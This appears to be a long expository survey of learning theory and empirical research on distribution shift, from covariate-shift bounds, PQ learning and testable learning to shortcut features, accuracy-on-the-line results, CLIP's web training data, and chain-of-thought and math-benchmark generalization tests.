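Patients can be counted by age, but no two X-rays are identical, so for images $Q(x)/P(x)$ has to be estimated. One way is to mix equal numbers of training and test scans and train a second program to tell them apart. If that program correctly gives a scan probability $q$ of being a test scan, the scan's weight is $q/(1-q)$. An old patient in the example has $q = 5/6$, which again gives a weight of 5. This method needs unlabeled test scans but no new diagnoses.

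Label shift allows a similar correction, with weights that depend on the diagnosis instead of the scan. The new rate of pneumonia is unknown, but we can estimate it from the model's output. Suppose the model flags 80% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients on held-back training data, and flags 31% of the new patients. If the new rate is $p$, then $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.31$, so $p$ is 30%.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

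Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that covers learners with labeled training data and unlabeled test data from a different distribution. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on office mail that mistakes many private messages for spam when it is used at home.

The best-known result in this field doesn't need the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed that every function $h$ in a hypothesis class $H$ satisfies

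$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_H(P, Q) + \lambda$$

The first term is the risk on the training distribution, which the learner can estimate in the usual way.

The second measures how differently the two input distributions look to the class. Take any two functions in $H$ and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on test inputs. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these frequencies that any pair can produce:

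$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_H(P,Q) = \max_{g,\,g' \in H}\Big|\Pr_{P}[g(x) \ne g'(x)] - \Pr_{Q}[g(x) \ne g'(x)]\Big|$$

A difference between $P$ and $Q$ adds nothing to the divergence if it doesn't affect the output of any function in the class. For example, a difference in the top left pixel of Corfield's digit images wouldn't matter if no function used that pixel. The divergence doesn't depend on labels, so unlabeled samples from both distributions are enough to estimate it when the VC dimension is finite.

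The last term is the combined error of the best single function on both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{g \in H}\big(R_P(g) + R_Q(g)\big)$$

To prove the bound, let $g^*$ be the function that achieves this minimum. If $h$ misdiagnoses a test patient, then either $g^*$ does too or the two functions disagree, so $R_Q(h)$ is at most $R_Q(g^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $Q$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on $P$ by at most half the divergence. On $P$ they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_P(h) + R_P(g^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

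The bound can be very loose. In the example with young and old patients, half the divergence is 40 points if the class contains two functions that agree on all the young and disagree on all the old. If $\lambda$ is 2 points, the bound is 3.8 + 40 + 2, or 45.8%, while the actual risk is 11%. The bound is this high because it must hold even if the model misdiagnoses all the additional old patients.

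The larger difficulty is that $\lambda$ contains $R_Q(g)$, an error rate on test labels that the learner doesn't have. Suppose the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs but every label is reversed. For a model with no training error, the first two terms of the bound are then zero, yet the model gets every test patient wrong. The bound still holds, because a function that is right on one distribution is wrong on the other, which makes $\lambda$ 100%, but the learner couldn't discover this from the available data. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues list contain a term that can't be estimated.

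Attempts to shrink the other terms can also increase $\lambda$. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) discusses methods that reweight the training examples to reduce the training error and the divergence together. The reweighting can raise $\lambda$ by any amount, and the learner cannot detect the increase because $\lambda$ is unobservable.

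### What unlabeled data cannot settle

In a second paper in 2010, Ben-David, Tyler Lu, Teresa Luu and Dávid Pál showed that a better analysis can't, in general, remove the divergence and $\lambda$ terms. They considered a learner with labeled training data and unlabeled test data, and three conditions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$. If covariate shift holds with only one of the other two, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed.

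The case with a large divergence resembles the case of the absent group. Suppose all the training patients are young, half the test patients are old, and two candidate rules agree on the young but give opposite answers for every old patient. One of the rules is right for everyone, so $\lambda$ is zero. The learner receives the same training data whichever rule is right. Each answer it gives for an old patient is wrong under exactly one of the rules, so its test risk is at least 25% under at least one of them.

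A large $\lambda$ can be just as harmful even when the divergence is tiny. Suppose brightness has 1,000 levels, and the training scans have only even levels and the test scans only odd ones, all equally likely. The functions in the class are thresholds, and two thresholds disagree on the scans that lie between them. Any such interval contains nearly equal shares of the even and odd levels, so half the divergence is at most 0.2 percentage points. Covariate shift also holds, trivially, because no input occurs in both sets. But if every training scan is healthy and every test scan shows pneumonia, a learner that fits the training data will be wrong on the whole test set. The learner can't distinguish this case from one where every test scan is healthy too.

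These are worst cases, and models often do better in practice than the theory suggests. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, try to explain this by assuming instead that some way of summarizing the inputs makes test examples resemble training examples and keeps the information needed for the diagnosis. The learner has a list of candidate summaries and must find a suitable one.

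Suppose the X-ray software could rely on either the texture of the lung or a mark that the scanner prints on the image. If the mark predicts the diagnosis poorly in training, labeled training data are enough to rule it out. If both predict it well but the new hospital's marks look unlike any in the training set, unlabeled scans from the new hospital will rule out the mark. If the marks look familiar but now go with different diagnoses, some labeled scans from the new hospital are needed, though only enough to choose between the two candidates. The divergence between the training and test distributions can be large in all three cases. The guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples, and only if the list of candidates includes a suitable summary.

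### Abstaining on single examples

Another way around the impossibility results is to let the classifier abstain on some inputs. Classifiers that abstain date back to work on character recognition in the 1950s, but until 2020 most of the theory assumed that training and test distributions match. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantee for abstaining classifiers that holds for arbitrary training and test distributions $P$ and $Q$ and covers every class of finite VC dimension. The paper calls its framework PQ learning.

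The learner receives labeled examples from $P$ and unlabeled ones from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, these must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] + \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

where $f$ is the true rule. The model must rarely abstain on patients like those in training, and it must rarely give a wrong answer to a test patient.

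The definition doesn't directly limit abstentions on test patients, because if every test patient has a disease absent from training, the model should abstain on all of them. But the abstention rate on $Q$ exceeds the rate on $P$ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability under $P$ and its probability under $Q$. For the young and old patients this distance is 40 percentage points, so a PQ learner with $\varepsilon = 2\%$ abstains on at most 42% of deployment patients. It may abstain on far fewer, since the training set included some old patients.

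The learner needs the unlabeled test examples as well as the option to abstain. Suppose a classifier errs on a single type of scan that is very rare in training. If the test set consists almost entirely of that type, the error rate is close to 100%. The learner can detect the problem only by seeing a large cluster of similar scans, because no single scan looks unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues mention COVID-19, which caused many new and similar abnormalities in lung scans at once.

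Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labeled training data, and let $S$ contain all possible inputs.
2. Search the class for a rival $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test examples, counting only those still in $S$.
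3. If there is such a rival, remove from $S$ every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop. Use $h$ for inputs in $S$ and abstain on the rest.

An ordinary learning program can do the search in step 2. We give it the training examples with the labels that $h$ assigns and the remaining test examples with the opposite labels, and weight errors on the training examples very heavily.

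Suppose the class contains brightness thresholds, and every healthy training scan is below 40 and every pneumonia scan is above 60. The program chooses the threshold 50 as $h$. Of 100 test scans, 30 lie between 50 and 60 and five lie between 40 and 50. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the threshold 60 is a valid rival, since it fits the training data equally well and disagrees with $h$ on 30 test scans. Rejectron therefore abstains between 50 and 60. The threshold 40 now disagrees with $h$ on only five scans, which is under the limit of 10, so the search ends. The true threshold lies between 40 and 60, so the model makes at most five errors. It has abstained on 30 test scans and no training scans.

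*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains why this works in general. The true rule fits the training data, so it is a possible rival. When the search stops, the examples still in $S$ that $h$ gets wrong make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all test examples, because otherwise the search would have found the true rule or another rival and continued. Rejectron never removes a training example from $S$, because every rival agrees with $h$ on all of them. New patients from $P$ resemble the training patients, so it will rarely abstain on them either. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test examples, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

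The guarantee holds even if the test examples don't come from a distribution. An adversary may see the training data, the true rule and $h$, and then choose the whole test set, as long as the learner picks $S$ afterward.

Rejectron needs more data than ordinary learning. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n$ examples of each kind, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms, compared with $d/n$ when the distributions match. With $d = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is about 3% instead of 0.1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the square root. If the best function in the class errs on a fraction $\eta$ of examples in both distributions, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is on the order of 10% for $\eta = 1\%$.

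They also tested a variant that doesn't use the training labels and looks for pairs of functions that agree on training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. The simplest version was trained on lowercase handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lowercase and capital letters. It abstained mostly on the capitals and was highly accurate on the rest. The experiment was small and controlled, and was intended only as a proof of concept.

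Abstaining can also be harmful. If a hospital trains its software on too few patients from some group, the software may abstain mostly on that group and so serve them worse. In such situations, Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more diverse training data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly searches for the function with the fewest errors, which is computationally infeasible in the worst case even for some very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, use a coarser decision that a program can make efficiently, which is whether to accept or reject the whole test set. Like Rejectron, their learner sees labeled training examples and unlabeled test examples. If it accepts, it outputs a classifier whose test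 error must be at most $\varepsilon$. It must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. Each of these two conditions may fail with a small probability $\delta$.

Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input variables, such as the average of age times blood pressure. The learner estimates every moment up to some degree $k$ on the test set and rejects if any differs noticeably from its value on the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the diagnosis.

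This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial. If the moments match up to a high enough degree, two polynomials that are close on average over the training distribution are also close on average over the test distribution. The functions in the class aren't polynomials, so the proof also requires each of them to lie between two polynomials that are close on average over the training distribution. The work required rises quickly with the degree, because 100 input variables have about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and about 4.6 million up to degree 4.

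The method assumes nothing about the test inputs, but it needs a well-behaved training distribution, such as a bell-shaped one or one in which all bit strings are equally likely. Under such conditions, Klivans and colleagues found efficient learners for halfspaces (the functions a linear perceptron can compute), decision trees and several other classes of functions.

For some classes of functions, certifying the classifier takes far more computation than learning it. A yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs is monotone if changing an input from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no. With $d$ inputs, ordinary learning of monotone functions takes time roughly $2^{\sqrt{d}}$ when all combinations of input values are equally likely, while any learner that must accept or reject needs on the order of $2^{d}$. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about a thousand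 steps compared with about $10^{30}$.

A rejection may also be uninformative, since the definition allows the learner to reject any test set whose distribution differs at all from the training distribution. The early algorithms did sometimes reject after tiny shifts. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by removing outliers. Its algorithm searches for regions where nearly all the points are foreign to the training distribution and discards the points in those regions. It accepts test sets whose distribution is within a total variation distance on the order of $\varepsilon$ from the training distribution. The same technique gave the first efficient PQ learners for halfspaces and decision trees, again for well-behaved training distributions.

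Neither kind of learner can detect concept shift, because both compare only inputs. If the inputs match but every label is reversed, the learner must accept, and it will be wrong about everyone. The definitions exclude this case by assuming one true rule for both distributions. Without that assumption, Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$, and prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. So accepting doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, because nobody can measure $\lambda$ without test labels.

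### How the two models are related

A PQ learner can be used to make one decision about the whole test set, by accepting the set if the learner abstains on only a small share of it and rejecting it otherwise. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, when nothing is assumed about the training distribution, any efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole test sets can also be converted into an efficient PQ learner, even though deciding about each patient seems harder.

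If the learner accepts, the conversion is easy because its classifier already has low error and can classify every input. If it rejects, the rejection distinguishes a sample of $m$ test inputs from a sample of $m$ training inputs, since the learner must accept when both samples come from $P$. When the inputs are swapped one at a time, at least one swap must change the probability of rejection by about $1/m$ or more, which gives a weak test for whether a single input came from the training or test data.

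The conversion combines many weak tests of this kind to divide the inputs into regions. The new learner abstains in regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test distribution. Other regions contain almost no test inputs, so it can give any answer there. In the remaining regions, the original learner accepts, and the new learner uses the original learner's classifier.

An efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that works for every training distribution would solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules such as "fever and cough, or low oxygen and a shadow" efficiently from examples. Because of the equivalence, the same is true of an efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole test sets. This explains why the efficient algorithms all assume a well-behaved training distribution.

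Klivans and colleagues avoided the obstacle for halfspaces by letting the learner query the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set. With these queries, an efficient PQ learner exists for every training distribution. To use this method, a hospital would need doctors to diagnose the cases that the program selects, including cases that no real patient has presented.

### A stricter measure of error

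When no function in the class is perfect, the usual guarantee for a learner that accepts is a test error of at most $\lambda$ plus the lowest training error in the class plus $\varepsilon$. This is weak even without a shift. If the best function errs on 5% of patients in both training and test data, then $\lambda$ is 10% and the guarantee is 15% plus $\varepsilon$, whereas standard learning theory would give 5% plus $\varepsilon$.

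Stavropoulos proposes a stricter condition called shift multiaccuracy. For every function $g$ in the class, the classifier $h$ must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq g(x)] \le R_P(g) + \varepsilon$$

If a function has a 5% error on the training data, $h$ may disagree with it on at most 5% of test inputs, plus $\varepsilon$. The learner can check this condition because it involves only training labels and test inputs. For the function $g^*$ that achieves $\lambda$, the condition implies that the test error of $h$ is at most $\lambda + \varepsilon$, without the additional training error term.

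In the example without a shift, the guarantee improves from 15% to 10%, plus $\varepsilon$. A conversion from earlier work then recovers the standard 5%, plus a term on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The classifier may need to answer partly at random. If two functions with low training error disagree on most test inputs, no classifier can stay close to both, and the learner has to reject.

The stricter condition also makes the problem at least as hard as ordinary learning when the class may contain no perfect classifier. For halfspaces on $d$ normally distributed inputs, the broad family of algorithms that use the data only through averages needs running time that grows at least as fast as $d$ raised to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The bound on test error still includes the unknown $\lambda$.

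### Stopping partway through a task

In the settings so far, the model gives one answer per patient. A program that recommends treatment makes a sequence of decisions, and each one affects the patient's later condition. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. Suppose a program learns to treat sepsis from one hospital's records, which include the patients' condition and the doses given. At a second hospital, patients respond differently, and the records show their condition but not the doses. The method assumes that the doctors at both hospitals follow the same policy, or rule for choosing a dose from a patient's condition.

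Running Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of patient histories needed would grow with the square of the number of decisions. SeqRejectron instead collects all the policies that match every recorded dose in the training data. It follows one of these policies, uses a small group of the others as validators, and stops as soon as any validator would choose a different dose.

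The program needs to stop before its policy departs from the doctors' policy, which it doesn't know. If we draw 99 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies, then by symmetry the challenger has at most a 1% chance of disagreeing with the program's policy before any validator does. The doctors' policy is not a random draw, so Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that some random way of choosing validators works about as well against every policy in the collection. The number of validators needed depends on the tolerated failure rate but not on the length of the treatment.

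If the policies are deterministic and the total cost of a treatment is bounded, the number of histories needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, however many decisions each history contains. This also requires using the same policy at every step, because different policies would each have to be learned.

If doctors choose partly at random, two policies may differ a little at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. SeqRejectron then adds up the small differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. The number of labeled histories it needs grows like $1/\varepsilon^5$. Growth like $1/\varepsilon^3$ is unavoidable even for a single decision, at least for learners that choose their policy from the given class. For $\varepsilon = 10\%$, ignoring other factors, these rates give 100 histories for deterministic policies and 100,000 for random ones, where the lower limit is 1,000.

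These guarantees cover only the costs before the program stops, but a patient in the middle of treatment still needs care. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyze a version in which the expert then takes over and all later costs count. SeqRejectron keeps the total cost close to that of the expert acting alone. So as long as a doctor is available when the program stops, it rarely leaves a patient in a condition that doctors can't reverse.

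## How trained models fail on shifted data, and what training on the web changed

Suppose a program learns to tell huskies from other dogs using photos in which every husky stands in snow and every other dog stands on grass. A rule based on the dog's appearance and a rule based on the background both make no training errors and have zero risk on the training distribution, so more photos of the same kind can't separate them. They give opposite answers for a husky on a lawn. The guarantees for matching distributions cover both rules equally well, so which one the program learns depends on other things, such as the network's architecture, the random starting values of its weights and the order of the photos during training.

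### Shortcuts and underspecification

The snow is a shortcut, or spurious feature: it predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the task. An exact tie between two rules is unlikely in real data, and the shortcut may have the lower training error. Suppose the snow rule is wrong on the 2% of training photos that break the pattern, while the best rule based on the dog's shape is wrong on 5% because some dogs are half hidden. A program that minimizes training error will choose the snow rule, which is the better choice on the training distribution. But if half the huskies and half the other dogs in later photos are in snow, the snow rule will be wrong on 50% of those photos, and the shape rule will still be wrong on 5%.

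Shortcuts are often simpler than the features that matter. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that networks tend to exploit the easiest features and neglect the rest. They trace this observation to the "urban tank legend". In the usual version, a network that seemed to detect tanks in photographs had learned to recognize cloudy weather, because all the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days.

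Researchers call a problem underspecified when the training data and method leave several rules possible. For example, in *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many image classifiers to detect breast cancer that had spread, using Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They tested the classifiers on images from a hospital that was not in the training set and that stained and imaged tissue differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on images like those in training, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

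The models differed in architecture and in their random starting weights. Results still varied a lot between architectures after averaging each over ten training runs, so the starting weights were not the only cause. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. A hospital choosing among these models by their accuracy on held-out images could not have told the best from the worst.

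### Accuracy on the line

Camelyon17 turned out to be an exception. In many other cases, ordinary accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on shifted data.

ImageNet is a collection of over a million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set for it by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photos, even though nobody had intended to shift the data. The models' ranking barely changed, and their new scores were close to a linear function of their old ones.

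Miller and colleagues then used more than 3,000 models to test how widely this pattern holds. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on the first, measured their accuracy on both, and plotted one against the other. They used the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, placing 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2. If a shift lowers every model's accuracy by half a unit on this scale, a model with 84% accuracy drops to 69%, but a model with 97.7% drops only to 93%.

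The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Re-collected ImageNet photos | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photos in ten categories | Re-collected CIFAR-10 photos | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
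| Wildlife photos, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest-neighbor classification fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, changing the network's size or using anywhere from 1% to 80% of the training data only moved a model along that line. So when the line holds, developers can improve a model's shifted accuracy by improving its ordinary accuracy, but none of these choices made a model more resistant to the shift than its ordinary accuracy predicted.

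Learning theory doesn't explain this regularity. Bounds based on the distance between two distributions limit how much a model's accuracy can differ between them, but they still allow two models with the same ordinary accuracy to differ widely on shifted data, as they did at the new hospital in Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues offer a candidate theory for normally distributed inputs, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the spread of the inputs in different directions. The theory correctly predicts one of their exceptions, in which random noise is added to the CIFAR-10 photos.

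### When the line reverses

Sanyal and colleagues found conditions under which models with higher accuracy on data like their training data do worse on shifted data. They trained more than 400 networks to classify the object in a satellite image as one of 30 kinds. They used an existing training set, built so that the region of the world partly predicted the label, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 50%. The shifted test set was the standard one for these images, without the added link between region and label.

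Among networks that had memorized every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on ordinary test data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when some labels were wrong but the networks had not memorized them all, for example because training had stopped early. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits whose color partly indicated the label, the correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were.

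To memorize a wrong label, a network has to rely on details that are irrelevant to the task, because nothing else distinguishes that example from the correctly labeled ones around it. The network therefore ends up with small weights on many irrelevant inputs, whose effects mostly cancel on the training distribution.

A shift can make the effects of irrelevant inputs add up, however. Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia if its score is above zero. It has a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 irrelevant inputs, and a new scanner lowers each of these inputs by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 10. If pneumonia scans had scores of around 5 before, the classifier now misses nearly all of them. With only 1,000 such inputs, the scores would drop by 1 and the diagnoses would stay the same.

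Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve this. If 1% of labels are wrong, 10,000 examples contain about 100 errors to memorize, and a million contain about 10,000. In simulations with linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets always raised accuracy on unshifted data, but lowered accuracy on shifted data when some labels were wrong.

These experiments combined planted shortcuts with very noisy labels, so they give little evidence of how often the line reverses in practice. Stopping training before the network memorizes the label errors seems a sensible precaution, since the reversal in the satellite images did not occur without memorization.

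### Looking for features that stay the same

If training data come from several places, or environments, a learner can look for features that work in all of them. Suppose the dog photos come in equal numbers from two countries, and half the dogs in each are huskies. The snow rule misclassifies 5% of photos in the first country and 15% in the second, while the shape rule misclassifies 12% in both. Ordinary training pools the photos and selects the snow rule, because its average error is 10%, compared with 12% for the shape rule. In a third country where snow is unrelated to breed, the snow rule misclassifies 50% of photos, while the shape rule may still misclassify 12%.

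Several methods would choose the shape rule here:

- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the highest error in any environment, which is 15% for snow and 12% for shape.
- VREx (variance risk extrapolation) adds a penalty for differences in error between environments. The shape rule has no penalty, so it wins if the penalty is large enough.
- IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features for which a single classifier is the best one in every environment. If errors are equally common for both kinds of dog, a photo with snow shows a husky 95% of the time in the first country and 85% in the second. No single probability is right for both, so IRM rejects the snow.

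On real data, ordinary training with careful selection among the trained models has often matched or outperformed methods designed for shifted data. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) cite a series of studies showing this in *When Shift Happens*. In one, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 tabular datasets. Models that used every recorded variable did better on both ordinary and shifted data than models restricted to variables that plausibly cause the outcome. This was surprising because causal relationships are expected to stay the same when the data shifts.

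Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome. For example, suppose three hospitals give a drug, and the change in a patient's health score is always the dose minus twice the severity of the disease. The hospitals record the dose and the outcome but not the severity.

| Hospital | Severity (unrecorded) | Doses | Change in health score |
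|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| B | 4 | 4, 5, 6 | −4, −3, −2 |
| C | 7 | 7, 8, 9 | −7, −6, −5 |

Within each hospital, each additional unit of the drug raises the score by 1 point. But the best-fitting straight line through all nine patients falls by 0.8 points per unit, because sicker patients receive more of the drug. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The drug would look harmful in a model trained on the pooled records.

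Methods that look for invariant features don't help here, because no rule based on the dose alone is right in all three hospitals. The relationship that stays the same involves severity, which the data doesn't include. In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that IRM, VREx and Group DRO learned the wrong direction, as ordinary regression did.

They argue that a model should instead learn what is specific to each environment. If we add each hospital's average dose as an input, it can stand in for severity, and the rule

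$$\text{change} = \text{dose} - 2 \times \text{average dose} + 2$$

is right for all nine patients. At a fourth hospital with a severity of 10 and doses of 10, 11 and 12, it correctly predicts −10, −9 and −8. A blood test that reflects severity would also help, even if whatever it measures has no effect on the outcome. This could explain why models that used all the variables did better than those that used only causal ones.

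The explanation is plausible for tabular data about people, which leaves out much that matters. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting who receives food stamps, since eligibility rules differ from state to state. However, the remedy requires a batch of inputs from the new hospital to calculate the average, and that average must reflect severity there as it did elsewhere. If doctors at the fourth hospital simply prefer high doses, the correction makes the predictions worse.

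Reweighting the training data has also disappointed, though in principle it can correct for covariate shift. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a thesis on how models learn from large unlabeled datasets, concludes that such heuristics usually don't work as expected under distribution shift. One difficulty is that a large network may fit every training example almost perfectly. The losses are then close to zero, so reweighting them changes very little.

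### CLIP and the training data of the web

Another way to deal with shifts is to train on so much data that hardly anything is missing. The argument is that the public web includes sketches, satellite images and medical scans, so inputs that would be out-of-distribution for an ImageNet model are in-distribution for a model trained on most of the web. In the earlier example with young and old patients, the old patients would then be rare in the training data instead of absent, and a model can still do badly on a rare group.

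CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-studied case. It learned from 400 million images with captions, and it classifies a photo by finding the best-matching caption from a list such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". It does much better than models trained on ImageNet on unusual images such as sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues investigated whether this was because CLIP had seen the test images, or close matches, during training (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023).

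LAION-400M is an open dataset for training models like CLIP. In a standard test set of sketches, 3.1% of the images had near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had near duplicates in ImageNet's training set. A model trained on LAION classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart. This comparison is only suggestive, since sketches with many copies online may also be easier to recognize.

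The researchers therefore retrained CLIP on LAION without the closest matches to the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was even closer to the sketch, which came to 8.3 million of 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches dropped from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photos would be expected to score about 14%, so the close matches accounted for only about 15% of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

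This rules out near copies as the main explanation, but CLIP may still have needed sketches in its training data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't claim to have tested CLIP on an unseen style. That would have required removing every sketch, and it is unclear what counts as one, since even a photo of a person with a tattoo contains a drawing.

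The expected score of 14% also needs some care, because it comes from the line for models trained on ImageNet, and CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, by testing both on the re-collected ImageNet photos. Which models did better depended on the dataset used as the reference. Among models with equal accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models usually did better on the new photos, but among models with equal accuracy on YFCC images, the ImageNet models usually did.

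Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies, using a plane instead of a line. This shrinks the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models. In a similar comparison between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the ImageNet models' advantage on re-collected CIFAR-10 photos dropped from 3.9 points to 0.6. On this evidence, training on the web mainly widens the range of images on which a model does well, but does little to help it resist a shift of a given size.

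### Reasoning steps on unfamiliar problems

The same question arises for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outsiders cannot examine the training data of most such models, so Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch on an artificial task for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025).

The task uses strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns CODE into PBQR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns CODE into ODEC. The model has to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string. Each step can use either operation, so there are four possible sequences.

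The models were right 100% of the time on combinations from the training set. When they were trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth, which moves a letter twice, their intermediate steps were always correct but only 0.01% of their answers were. In another test, the models learned the two different operations in one order and had to perform them in the other, which doesn't change the result. Their answers were always right, but their steps were always wrong. The written steps were therefore a poor guide to how these models reached their answers.

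Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or removing letters to produce four. The results were similar for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues saw the same trends when they fine-tuned two existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on the task.

They support their interpretation with a bound in which the test risk is at most the training error, plus a term for sampling error, plus twice the total variation distance between training and test data. But if a combination never occurs in training, that distance is 1, its largest possible value. The bound then allows any error rate, so it is consistent with the failures but doesn't predict them.

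These results are also hard to apply to commercial models. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn the operations as separable parts, whereas web text contains a huge number of procedures combined in different ways. The failures were also easy to repair, since the models quickly learned the new combination when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. If web text contains even a few examples of most kinds of problem, similar failures may be much rarer in practice.

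### Changing the numbers and the wording

Researchers can also test existing models by altering familiar problems. Many use GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. The problems and answers have been online since 2021, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in math word problems. In one original problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. A program derived a formula for each problem, chose new small numbers and recalculated the answer. After automatic checks, 732 altered problems remained.

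GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 87.8% of the altered problems, DeepSeek-R1 70B solved 80.6%, and Google's Gemma4 31B solved 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report these figures as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%, because they altered only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form.

The other two models, however, had scored 83.0% and 81.4% on the original problems, including some that GPT-OSS had failed, so their new scores should be compared with those figures rather than with 100%. By that comparison, DeepSeek's score changed by only about 2 points and Gemma's by about 7, although the altered problems were probably easier than average before they were altered. On MAWPS, a simpler set of problems, both models scored higher after the alterations than before, which shows how much the selection of problems affects the results. Even the 12-point drop for GPT-OSS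 may overstate the effect of the alterations, because a model that solves a problem once may fail on a second attempt, and the automatic checks may have missed errors in some of the altered problems.

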